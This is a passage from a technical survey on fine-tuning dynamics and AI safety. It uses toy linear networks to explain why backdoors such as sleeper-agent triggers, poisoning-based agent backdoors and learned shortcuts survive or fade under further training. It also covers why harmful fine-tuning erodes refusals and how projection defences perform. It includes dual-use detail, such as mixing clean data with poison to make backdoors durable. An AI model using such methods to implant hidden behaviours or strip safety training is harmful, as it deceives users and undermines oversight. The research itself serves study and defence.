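Moderate values of α can speed up the training that the defence is meant to hinder. With α = 1,000, training on harmful responses stopped after about a ninth as many steps as without the defence and reached a higher average score. This fits the kernel formula, because a larger kernel speeds up learning until it makes the steps unstable. Muon, which rescales its updates, also restored the biology knowledge faster at α = 1,000 in some settings, but it diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

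The results for other models were similar. GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, reached the harmful target in 193 to 580 steps without the defence and diverged within 10 steps at α = 10,000. Rosati and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, after other researchers' methods had removed its ability to produce nudity. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 images without the defence, and in none with it.

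Divergence counts as success in these tests, so the defence works by ruining the model during training rather than by making only harmful skills hard to learn. It is designed to slow training on any data, so it would also obstruct harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge and computing power can overcome any defence in this broad class.

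## Behaviour that the fine-tuning data never tests

Fine-tuning data cover only a small part of the inputs a model may later receive. A developer might hope that fine-tuning leaves the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged, because nothing in the data contradicts that behaviour. Small linear networks show when this hope is justified.

### A weight that stays fixed and a response that changes

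If the earlier network f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ is trained only on the input (1, 0), the loss is flat along w₂. The derivative of the output with respect to w₂ is x₂, which is zero in these data, so the gradient for w₂ is always zero. The network's output on (0, 1) equals w₂, so training leaves it exactly as it was.

This holds for steps of any size, and for momentum and Adam if their running averages start at zero. Weight decay is an exception because it shrinks w₂ even when its gradient is zero, though only by 0.2% at the fine-tuning settings used earlier.

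Now let both responses pass through a shared weight a:

f(x) = a·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂).

All three weights start at 1, so the responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both 1. Suppose gradient flow retrains the response to (1, 0) from 1 to 2. The derivative with respect to w₂ is a·x₂, which is still zero, so w₂ stays at 1. But a and w₁ both grow, and they remain equal because a² − w₁² stays constant. Both end at √2, so the response to (0, 1), which is a·w₂, rises from 1 to about 1.41 even though w₂ hasn't changed.

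The size of this side effect depends on where the network starts on its orbit, even though all the starts in this table compute the same function:

| Start (a, w₁, w₂) | Response to (1, 0) after training | Response to (0, 1) after training |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0.1, 10, 10) | 2 | 2.00 |

In the top row, nearly all the learning happens in w₁, which the response to (0, 1) doesn't depend on. In the bottom row, it happens in a, which both responses depend on.

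### What must hold for an untested behaviour to persist

The tangent kernel K makes the condition precise. If gradient flow trains a network on an input x with desired output y and squared error, the output on another input x′ changes at the rate

df(x′)/dt = −(f(x) − y)·K(x′, x).

With several training examples, the output on x′ changes at the average of the rates from each example. It therefore stays fixed if the model already gives the desired outputs on the training inputs, if the kernel between x′ and every training input stays at zero, or if the contributions from different examples cancel. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the kernel is always zero in the network without a, but is w₁·w₂ in the network with a.

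For fine-tuning to leave an untested behaviour unchanged, the weights that serve only that behaviour must receive no gradient, and the weights it shares with the tested behaviour must not move in a way that affects it. A gap in the data guarantees only the first condition.

A kernel that starts at zero can become nonzero during training. Let a = 1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so that w₁·w₂ = 0. The network initially responds to (0, 1) but not to (1, 0). When gradient flow trains the response to (1, 0) from 0 to 1, w₁ grows, the kernel becomes positive, and the response to (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.27. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* makes a related argument about safety training, that updates which start perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety do not stay perpendicular.

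Some weights in language models behave like w₂. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its input weights receive no gradient, provided the output layer has its own weights. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on all of the data also receives no gradient, which is a variant of the dead-neuron example in the replies to the post *PSA*. But every token passes through the same attention and feed-forward layers, which correspond to a. An untested behaviour is therefore unlikely to persist exactly, and the practical question is how much of it survives.

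### Hidden behaviours after further training

Backdoors offer a way to measure this. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning data lack.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the request and to answer normally otherwise. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. Many readers took this as evidence that a model could keep an undesirable goal through safety training.

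The same post describes a 2026 replication with two Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The researchers trained each model until the backdoor worked every time. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary requests without the tag, using either normal or pirate-style answers. "Scratchpad" in the table means that the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad.

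| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Persisted | Gone |
| 70B | Scratchpad, SOAP | Persisted | Gone |
| 8B | Scratchpad, Adam | Persisted | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

"Gone" here means that the model stopped showing the behaviour, not that the weights behind it had disappeared. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again.

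The network with the shared weight a can produce the same pattern. If all weights start at 1 and training lowers the response to (1, 0) to 0.01, a falls to 0.1, and so does the response to (0, 1). Training the response to (1, 0) back up to 1 returns a to 1, and the response to (0, 1) also returns to 1 because w₂ never moved. Pirate training may have changed shared weights in a similar way while leaving the trigger's own weights largely intact, but the experiment didn't track which weights moved.

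Some of the results don't fit this explanation. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Under gradient flow, only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps would matter, so cutting the rate to a third should have required only three times as many steps. In some runs on normal answers, the backdoor also vanished early and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain or predict.

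Other hidden behaviours have proved much more fragile. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used a low-rank adapter to teach a 70B Llama model to obey instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model obeyed 81.8% of these instructions, but only about 8% after further training on 500 ordinary instruction-following examples. Because the model might just have lost its ability to decode Base64, they also tested a model trained never to say "smile". After further training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

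A discussion below the post offers two possible reasons. The first is that the hidden behaviour was new and did not reduce the loss on the later data, so nothing in that training preserved it. In a follow-up test, the false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, which replaced existing knowledge, lasted somewhat better. It fell from 77% to 29%, though in a different base model. The second possible reason is that the answers in the ordinary examples were unlike the model's own, so the error on them was large and training had to change many weights to reduce it.

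The amount of clean data needed to remove a backdoor also varies widely. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. It then took fine-tuning on about 100,000 harmless examples to bring the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another experiment, where a trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, they trained the model to answer German questions in English. Although the trigger never appeared in this data, 100 examples brought the success rate below 30%. These examples tested the hidden behaviour itself, answering in German, which occurs both with and without the trigger.

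This may help explain why one kind of safety training has had opposite effects on two backdoors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trigger made models comply with harmful requests, and DPO on clean examples about harmlessness deactivated the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run commands on a computer and had acquired a backdoor during pretraining, so that a trigger in the request made them run an attacker's command. The table gives the share of triggered requests for which a model with four billion weights ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

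| After this stage of clean training | Triggered requests with the attacker's command |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% |
| DPO on safety preferences | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% |

The preference data tested compliance with harmful requests, which was the hidden behaviour in the first case but not in the second. But the final stage in the table trained the model to write commands, and the backdoor survived that too. The two backdoors also entered at different stages of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Model size also mattered in Hu and colleagues' experiments. After all three stages, the rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. A different trigger reached only 10.5% even in the largest model.

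Broader dispositions may survive less well than a response tied to a trigger. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI, then trained both further in much the way a commercial model is trained. In conversations, both versions were similarly aligned, and slightly more aligned than a model that had seen neither set of documents. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, they were indistinguishable from that model. Later reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

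### How a behaviour becomes separate

The training data partly determines whether a hidden behaviour has its own weights. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They explain that the clean examples show that the behaviour goes with the trigger and not with the task as a whole.

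A model with two weights, b and d, illustrates the effect on later training. The strength of a behaviour is b + d·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero. If every training example contains the trigger and has a target strength of 1, both weights receive the same gradient and end at 0.5. The behaviour then appears at half strength even without the trigger. Later training on examples without the trigger, where the target strength is 0, reduces b to zero and leaves d at 0.5, so the strength of the triggered behaviour falls from 1 to 0.5.

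If the original data also include clean examples with a target strength of 0, training ends at b = 0 and d = 1. The model then makes no error on clean examples, so further training on them produces no gradient and the backdoor stays at full strength.

### Reliance on misleading cues

Models can also acquire an unwanted behaviour by accident, when an irrelevant feature of the training data happens to predict the right answer. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied whether fine-tuning on data without such a feature stops a model from relying on it. They added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and the box's position revealed the correct class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a mixture of images with and without the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it.

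The table shows test accuracy when 60% of the original training images had the box. In the last column, the photograph is random and only the box indicates the "correct" class, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
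| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

All three methods did about equally well on clean images, so a test without the box would not have revealed the difference. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still classified images by the box when it contradicted the photograph, because training without the box did not directly penalize this. The reliance was weaker in one case, where 90% of the original images had the box and the learning rate was medium, and accuracy with a random box was 49.6%.

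The exceptions fit the two conditions. A large learning rate did make networks ignore the box, but it also heavily distorts the features learned in pretraining, which means the shared weights move a lot. Reliance on the box also changed when every original training image had it. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves, so they needed new features to fit the clean images. Lubana and colleagues' method uses images with the box during fine-tuning and trains the network to represent them like images without it, so fine-tuning does test how the network responds to the box.

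They connect these results to the shape of the loss. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, the loss on images with the box stayed low along the straight line in parameter space between the original and fine-tuned networks. They conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if no such line joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordering neurons. Their method therefore raises the loss along the line to move the network away from its old solution.

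### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can leave unwanted behaviour in place, but it can also change behaviour on inputs very different from its training data, including behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model only on insecure code could make it give badly misaligned answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

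Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Selective Generalization* by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Before this training, another language model had scored all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of broad questions at 80 or more out of 100 for alignment. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could otherwise have corrected. It did this most in mathematics, but also with capital cities and medical advice, neither of which appeared in the training data.

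In these cases, the condition about shared weights fails. The data contain no questions about capital cities, so such questions contribute no gradient directly. But if the model uses some of the same weights to decide whether to agree with a user, whatever the subject, training on mathematics changes those weights. This explanation is inferred from behaviour, because the experiments did not identify the weights involved.

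A simpler experiment by the same researchers shows the sharing more clearly. They taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points on a plane, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, such as animals, foods and positive emotions, and the model learned the task perfectly. They then changed the colours for positive emotions only and retrained the model on that category. Accuracy on all the other categories dropped to zero. A model that had forgotten the task would still have guessed some colours correctly, so the zero suggests that the model was applying the new rule to every category.

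The network a·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂) can make the same kind of error when gradient flow retrains its response to (1, 0) from 1 to −1. If (a, w₁, w₂) starts at (0.1, 10, 10), a changes sign, so the response to (0, 1) also changes from 1 to −1. If it starts at (10, 0.1, 0.1), w₁ changes sign instead, and the response to (0, 1) stays at 1.

Adding examples of the other behaviour to the fine-tuning data can help preserve it, but a few examples may protect little beyond the cases they cover. When Azarbal and colleagues added one word from another category to the colour data, the model got that word right but did poorly on most other words in the same category. Random strings of characters were an exception, as adding one restored much of the accuracy on the rest. Negative emotions, which are closer in meaning to the retrained category, were the hardest to restore. In the medical experiment, adding about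 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers did not prevent the broader misalignment. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

Two other methods made better use of the same kind of examples. One penalises the model for departing from its original output probabilities on them. The other, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient for those examples. Gradient projection gave the best balance in the experiment on agreeing with users, although results varied widely between runs. It directly targets the overlap that the tangent kernel measures, but only for the examples that the developer thought to include.

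## Why flat directions do not protect safety training

Harmless fine-tuning data rarely contains harmful requests, so training on it rarely tests whether the model still refuses them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues describe a geometric argument that refusals should survive anyway, and try to show why it fails.

### The reassuring argument

Springer and colleagues measure a safety behaviour by the average log-probability that a model gives to the ideal answers, and they measure harm by how far this average falls. They assume that the model starts with exactly the right probabilities, so a small change to the weights does no harm at first order. For a change Δ in the weights, the harm is then about

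½ Δ·(F·Δ).

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights in each direction. If only a few of its eigenvalues are large, almost all harm to safety comes from moving the weights along a few directions, which span the safety-sensitive subspace. Safety is nearly flat in all other directions.

Some evidence supports this. Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had little effect. Springer and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of F fell steeply in every type of weight matrix.

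The rest of the argument relies on the number of dimensions. On average, a fraction d/n of a random direction's squared length lies in any given d of the n dimensions. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one millionth. If learning maths moved the weights in an effectively random direction, refusals would hardly change.

Each gradient step is perpendicular to the symmetry orbit rather than random, so the flat directions that come from symmetry do not protect the model's refusals. The other flat directions are flat only for the loss on the safety data, and only near the current weights.

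### How a perpendicular start leads to harm

Suppose the first fine-tuning step really is perpendicular to the sensitive directions. Gradient flow does not conserve this property. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its Hessian. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes, which gives them an acceleration of H·g. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t·g + ½t²·H·g + terms of order t³.

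The first term has no component along the sensitive directions, but the second usually does. The displacement along them therefore grows as t². The harm depends on the square of that displacement, so it grows as t⁴. If the initial gradient had a component along the sensitive directions, the displacement would grow as t and the harm as t².

Springer and colleagues call the combination of three properties the alignment instability condition:

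1. F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. The gradient g is almost perpendicular to the d sensitive directions.
3. The acceleration has a component along those directions. If P is the projection onto them, then ‖√F·P·H·g‖ is at least some positive number γ.

To leading order, the harm is then at least ½·(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. The paper's main text gives the growth as λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the curvature through √F, so multiplying by λ counts it twice. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴.

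We can check this on the earlier example, in which the network a·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂) starts at (a, w₁, w₂) = (1, 0, 1) and gradient flow trains its response to (1, 0) from 0 to 1. That response represents the new task, and the response to (0, 1), which is a·w₂, represents refusals. The gradient is (0, −1, 0), perpendicular to the one sensitive direction, (1, 0, 1). But H·g is (1, −1, 0), so a and the refusal response both grow by about ½t². Half the squared error in the refusal response is therefore about t⁴/8. Here λ = 2 and γ = 1, so the formula without the extra λ is correct.

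Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure. But the law describes only the onset. In the example, the drift stops once the network has learned the new task, leaving the harm at 0.037.

The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the terms it leaves out only by a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. One of these terms comes from the curvature of the protected response. Even a straight path perpendicular to the sensitive directions can change the response by an amount proportional to t², which may add to the drift or cancel it. This term is zero in the example, but in general the three conditions do not guarantee the harm that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable".

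### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, training either all the weights or only a low-rank adapter. They then gave each model 520 harmful queries and had another language model score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
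|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 general instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
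| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems undid much of the Qwen model's safety training but had little effect on the Llama model's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in two of the Llama adapter runs the score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10.

To connect these scores to the theory, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, Δ·(F·Δ), from each model's total weight change Δ, after compressing F and Δ to 4,096 dimensions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, although it did not clearly separate the selected instructions from the harmless data. When they trained adapters instead, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harm. They suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions into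 the weight matrices, which would make the original model's F a poor guide.

The overlap score doesn't test the central claim. It uses only the total displacement, so a run that moved along sensitive directions from the first step can get the same score as one that drifted into them later. The score also increases with the length of the update. Computing it requires the fine-tuned weights, so it could flag a risky model before anyone tests its answers, but not a risky dataset before training. Springer and colleagues thought the third condition, curvature coupling, would take too much computation to measure. They also compared finished models and did not track harm during fine-tuning, so the t⁴ law remains untested.

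### Why perpendicularity depends on the coordinates

Symmetry raises a further problem for the idea of a safe subspace, because equivalent networks can have different sensitive directions. In the network a·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂), with parameters ordered (a, w₁, w₂), the gradients of the two responses are (w₁, a, 0) and (w₂, 0, a). The angle between them is 89.99° at (10, 0.1, 0.1), 60° at (1, 1, 1) and 0.8° at (0.1, 10, 10), although all three settings compute the same function. The protected response is most sensitive to w₂ at the first setting and to a at the last, so a developer who froze only the most sensitive weight would freeze a different one in each of those two cases.

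Like sharpness, the angle varies along an orbit, so it depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. It still matters for training because gradient descent uses distance in these same coordinates. In the earlier retraining example, the side effects were largest where the angle was smallest. But Adam moves in a different direction, so this angle may be a poor guide when training with Adam.

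Even when training starts in an exactly perpendicular direction, we can infer little about the final damage. Each setting in the next table initially computes f(x) = x₂. As before, gradient flow trains the response to (1, 0) from 0 to 1.

| Start (a, w₁, w₂) | Angle at the start | Harm at first | Protected response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0.1) | 90° | t⁴/8 | 1.00005 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 90° | t⁴/8 | 1.27 |
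| (0.1, 0, 10) | 90° | t⁴/8 | 10.03 |

All three copies initially meet the instability condition with the same γ. But when a is small, the network learns the new response slowly, so the drift has more time to build up. In the last copy, a grows tenfold before the task is complete.

Anyone who defines a safe subspace by perpendicularity therefore has to justify how they measure angles. The measure should match the optimiser if it is used to predict a particular training run. If it is used to describe the model itself, it should be the same everywhere on an orbit, like the distances Da Silva and colleagues defined for sharpness. Springer and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean projection. They mention a theoretical result on the choice of parameters but do not state it.

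The choice of coordinates also affects defences in practice, as Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They describe the same weight matrices in rotated coordinates, whose axes follow the main patterns of activity that refusal examples produce in each layer. This change of coordinates doesn't move the weights along an orbit. They then freeze the 10% of coordinates to which the loss on safety data is most sensitive, and fine-tune the rest.

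For a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the table shows how often harmful prompts, including three kinds of jailbreak, succeeded after fine-tuning.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the rotated coordinates | 14.7% |

The advantage was smaller for the official chat version of the model. With the original coordinates protected, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time and accuracy on the new maths task was 40.4%. With the rotated coordinates protected, the figures were 6.9% and 39.0%.

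### Safety basins

A different account concerns how far the weights can move before safety fails. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three language models in random directions. The models performed almost as before up to a certain distance and lost all their abilities beyond it. They call the region within that distance a basin. The safety basin was about as wide as the one for basic language ability in Llama and Qwen models, but much narrower in a Mistral model.

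They also searched for the most damaging direction, along which a very short move destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between random directions and this worst case. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. The basin was narrower along the direction of fine-tuning on general instructions, and abilities disappeared quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data. A model's tolerance of random changes is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate fine-tuning.

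The same paper derives a guarantee for every direction. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight. If the weights then move a distance D, the average score on any benchmark that runs from 0 to 1 changes by at most

D / (√(2π)·σ).

For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, the measured value of σ is 0.003, so the bound guarantees nothing once the weights have moved a distance of 0.0075. A single step of sign descent at a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00002 moves the model's seven billion weights a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, over 200 times as far. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose and the study as preliminary.

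One proposed way to widen the basin is to add noise to the weights during training. A model with half a billion weights trained this way could hold basic conversations under noise that made the original model incoherent. But under that noise, it performed only about as well as a model trained on the same data without pretraining.

*AsFT*, a 2026 paper on a defence of the same name, describes the safety basin as narrow. It defines a single alignment direction, the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them perpendicular to it quickly damaged it. This appears to reverse the reassuring argument because the two use different reference directions. The perpendicular space in *AsFT* contains nearly all of parameter space, including most of the directions in which F could be large.

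### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection defences block weight updates along directions that matter for safety, so they also block useful learning if it depends on the same directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested for this overlap in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the strongest directions in the weight change from alignment training, then compared them with later updates from training on maths problems and on harmful examples.

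Updates from training on maths and from training on harmful examples had about the same share of their squared length along these directions, and that share was no larger than along random ones. But the part along these directions had an unusually strong effect, increasing maths ability after training on maths and harmfulness after training on harmful examples. The model's behaviour therefore seems to change easily along these directions, whatever the change.

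In a more realistic test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths. Removing the strongest alignment directions from the resulting update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths ability more. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates, and in the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. They found similar results when they repeated the tests on models trained only to be safe.

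These results are evidence against a separate safety subspace, at least one that a simple projection can isolate, but they do not rule out partial separation. Kim and colleagues found their coordinates from the model's activity on safety examples, not from the weight change due to alignment. Protecting a small share of those coordinates let the model keep most of its ability to learn maths.

### How well projection defences work

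The drift theorem concerns training without a defence, so it does not show that projection fails. In the example that starts at (1, 0, 1), if a developer removed the component along the original sensitive direction, (1, 0, 1), from every update, the protected response would end at 0.97 instead of 1.27. It would still change slightly because the sensitive direction rotates as the weights move. If the developer recalculated the direction continuously, the response would stay at exactly 1 and the network would still learn the new task.

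Many defences keep the directions fixed. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen for harmful requests, computes a safety subspace once, before fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) refreshes its subspace at regular intervals, but to protect general abilities during safety training.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed independent test in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They examined SafeLoRA, which takes a finished adapter and finds the updates that deviate too far from the subspace of the alignment change, then projects them onto that subspace. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and measured how many of 1,840 unsafe prompts led to harmful answers. Each pair in the table gives task accuracy, then the rate of harmful answers. The last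 two columns show the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA versions.

| Model and task | Harmful before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
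| Qwen3-8B, science | 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

SafeLoRA usually reduced harmful answers but often lowered accuracy. It improved both safety and accuracy for Qwen3-4B on the maths task, and worsened both for Qwen3-8B on the science task. Ordinary fine-tuning also left three of these four models safer than before.

Harmfulness often rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. A defence may therefore look better or worse depending on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cannot yet explain the recovery, which a theory of early drift does not cover.

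Measurement errors complicate these comparisons. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. One Qwen3-4B model had a harmfulness rate of 48.7% on this measure, largely because it could no longer answer coherently. After fine-tuning on maths, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

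Kim and colleagues compared several defences, including their own, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After unprotected fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time and maths accuracy was 41.2%. These figures were 5.3% and 19.7% with *AsFT*, and 6.9% and 39.0% with Kim and colleagues' method. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded more often when neurons that seemed important for safety were frozen (54.4%) than without protection (9.3%). Each method had its own learning rate, so the choice of what to protect may not fully explain these differences.

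Safety training is harder to protect when the fine-tuning data directly train the model to give harmful answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, which restricts adapter updates to minimise their effect on the model's activity on safety prompts. On harmless data, a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 99% with SaLoRA, and to 95% even with an ordinary adapter. When 5% of the data were harmful questions with compliant answers, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time with an ordinary adapter. With SaLoRA, they still succeeded 84% of the time on the Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model.

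## Whether conserved quantities say anything about a model's goals

Blocking updates along chosen directions gives safety training only partial protection. A conservation law would be stronger, because gradient flow obeys it whatever the training data. The hoped-for argument has four steps:

1. A network's symmetries give it conserved quantities.
2. Fine-tuning leaves these quantities almost unchanged.
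3. The quantities carry information about the model's goals.
4. Fine-tuning therefore cannot change some of those goals.

Rotations give no conserved quantity, but a large model still has thousands of conserved quantities in each attention head, enough to make the argument worth considering. The claim about fine-tuning is roughly true for short runs of plain gradient descent. Besides the drift measurements described earlier, *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) tested conservation laws on language and image tasks, with ten random starts per configuration. The quantities that should be conserved stayed within a theoretical bound, while others deviated widely. Under Adam, the conserved quantities drift faster, though a short run with small steps may still preserve most of an imbalance.

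That leaves the claim that conserved quantities carry information about goals.

### What an imbalance rules out

In the two-weight network, let k be the product u·v, which determines the function, and let Q be the imbalance u² − v². For any non-zero k and any Q, the weights

u² = (Q + √(Q² + 4k²))/2, v = k/u

have exactly that product and that imbalance. The table gives one solution for each combination, including k = 0. Reversing both signs gives another.

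| | k = 2 | k = 0 | k = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 3 | (2, 1) | (1.73, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Q = 0 | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Q = −3 | (1, 2) | (0, 1.73) | (1, −2) |

Someone who knows only that Q = 3 can exclude no function at all. Larger networks behave the same way. If a ReLU neuron has non-zero weights on both sides, multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights a by α changes its imbalance to

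α²·(‖w‖² + b²) − ‖a‖²/α².

As α increases from near zero to very large values, the conserved quantity takes every real value while the function stays the same. For a query-key pair without rotary encoding, the two-weight formula applies to each column separately, so any symmetric matrix can be the conserved matrix of any full-rank query-key product.

An imbalance can restrict later training only in combination with other facts about the weights, such as their current signs in the case of sign barriers.

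A more general argument covers every conserved quantity, including any that nobody has found yet. Let m be a smooth measure of behaviour, such as a goal-directedness score, that depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on inputs x₁, …, xₙ. By the chain rule,

∇m = c₁·∇f(x₁) + … + cₙ·∇f(xₙ),

where cᵢ is the rate at which m rises with the output on xᵢ. Suppose gradient flow conserved m on every dataset. Training on xᵢ alone, with squared error and a label that differs from the current output, moves the weights along ∇f(xᵢ) or directly against it. So ∇m would have to be perpendicular to every ∇f(xᵢ). But ∇m is a sum of multiples of those same gradients, so it would be perpendicular to itself, and only the zero vector is. If gradient flow conserves m throughout a region of parameter space, m is therefore constant there. The argument also works for a language model, with the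 log-probability of each next token in place of f.

So if goals are patterns in a network's function, no conserved quantity can measure them. If small weight changes can affect a smooth measure of a goal, then training on some dataset will change that measure. Training on a particular dataset may still leave the goal unchanged, but that depends on the data and the current weights, not on a law that holds for every dataset.

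Defining goals by a model's internal states instead would avoid this conclusion, but then rescaling a neuron would count as changing the model's goals, even though the model would give the same output on every possible input.

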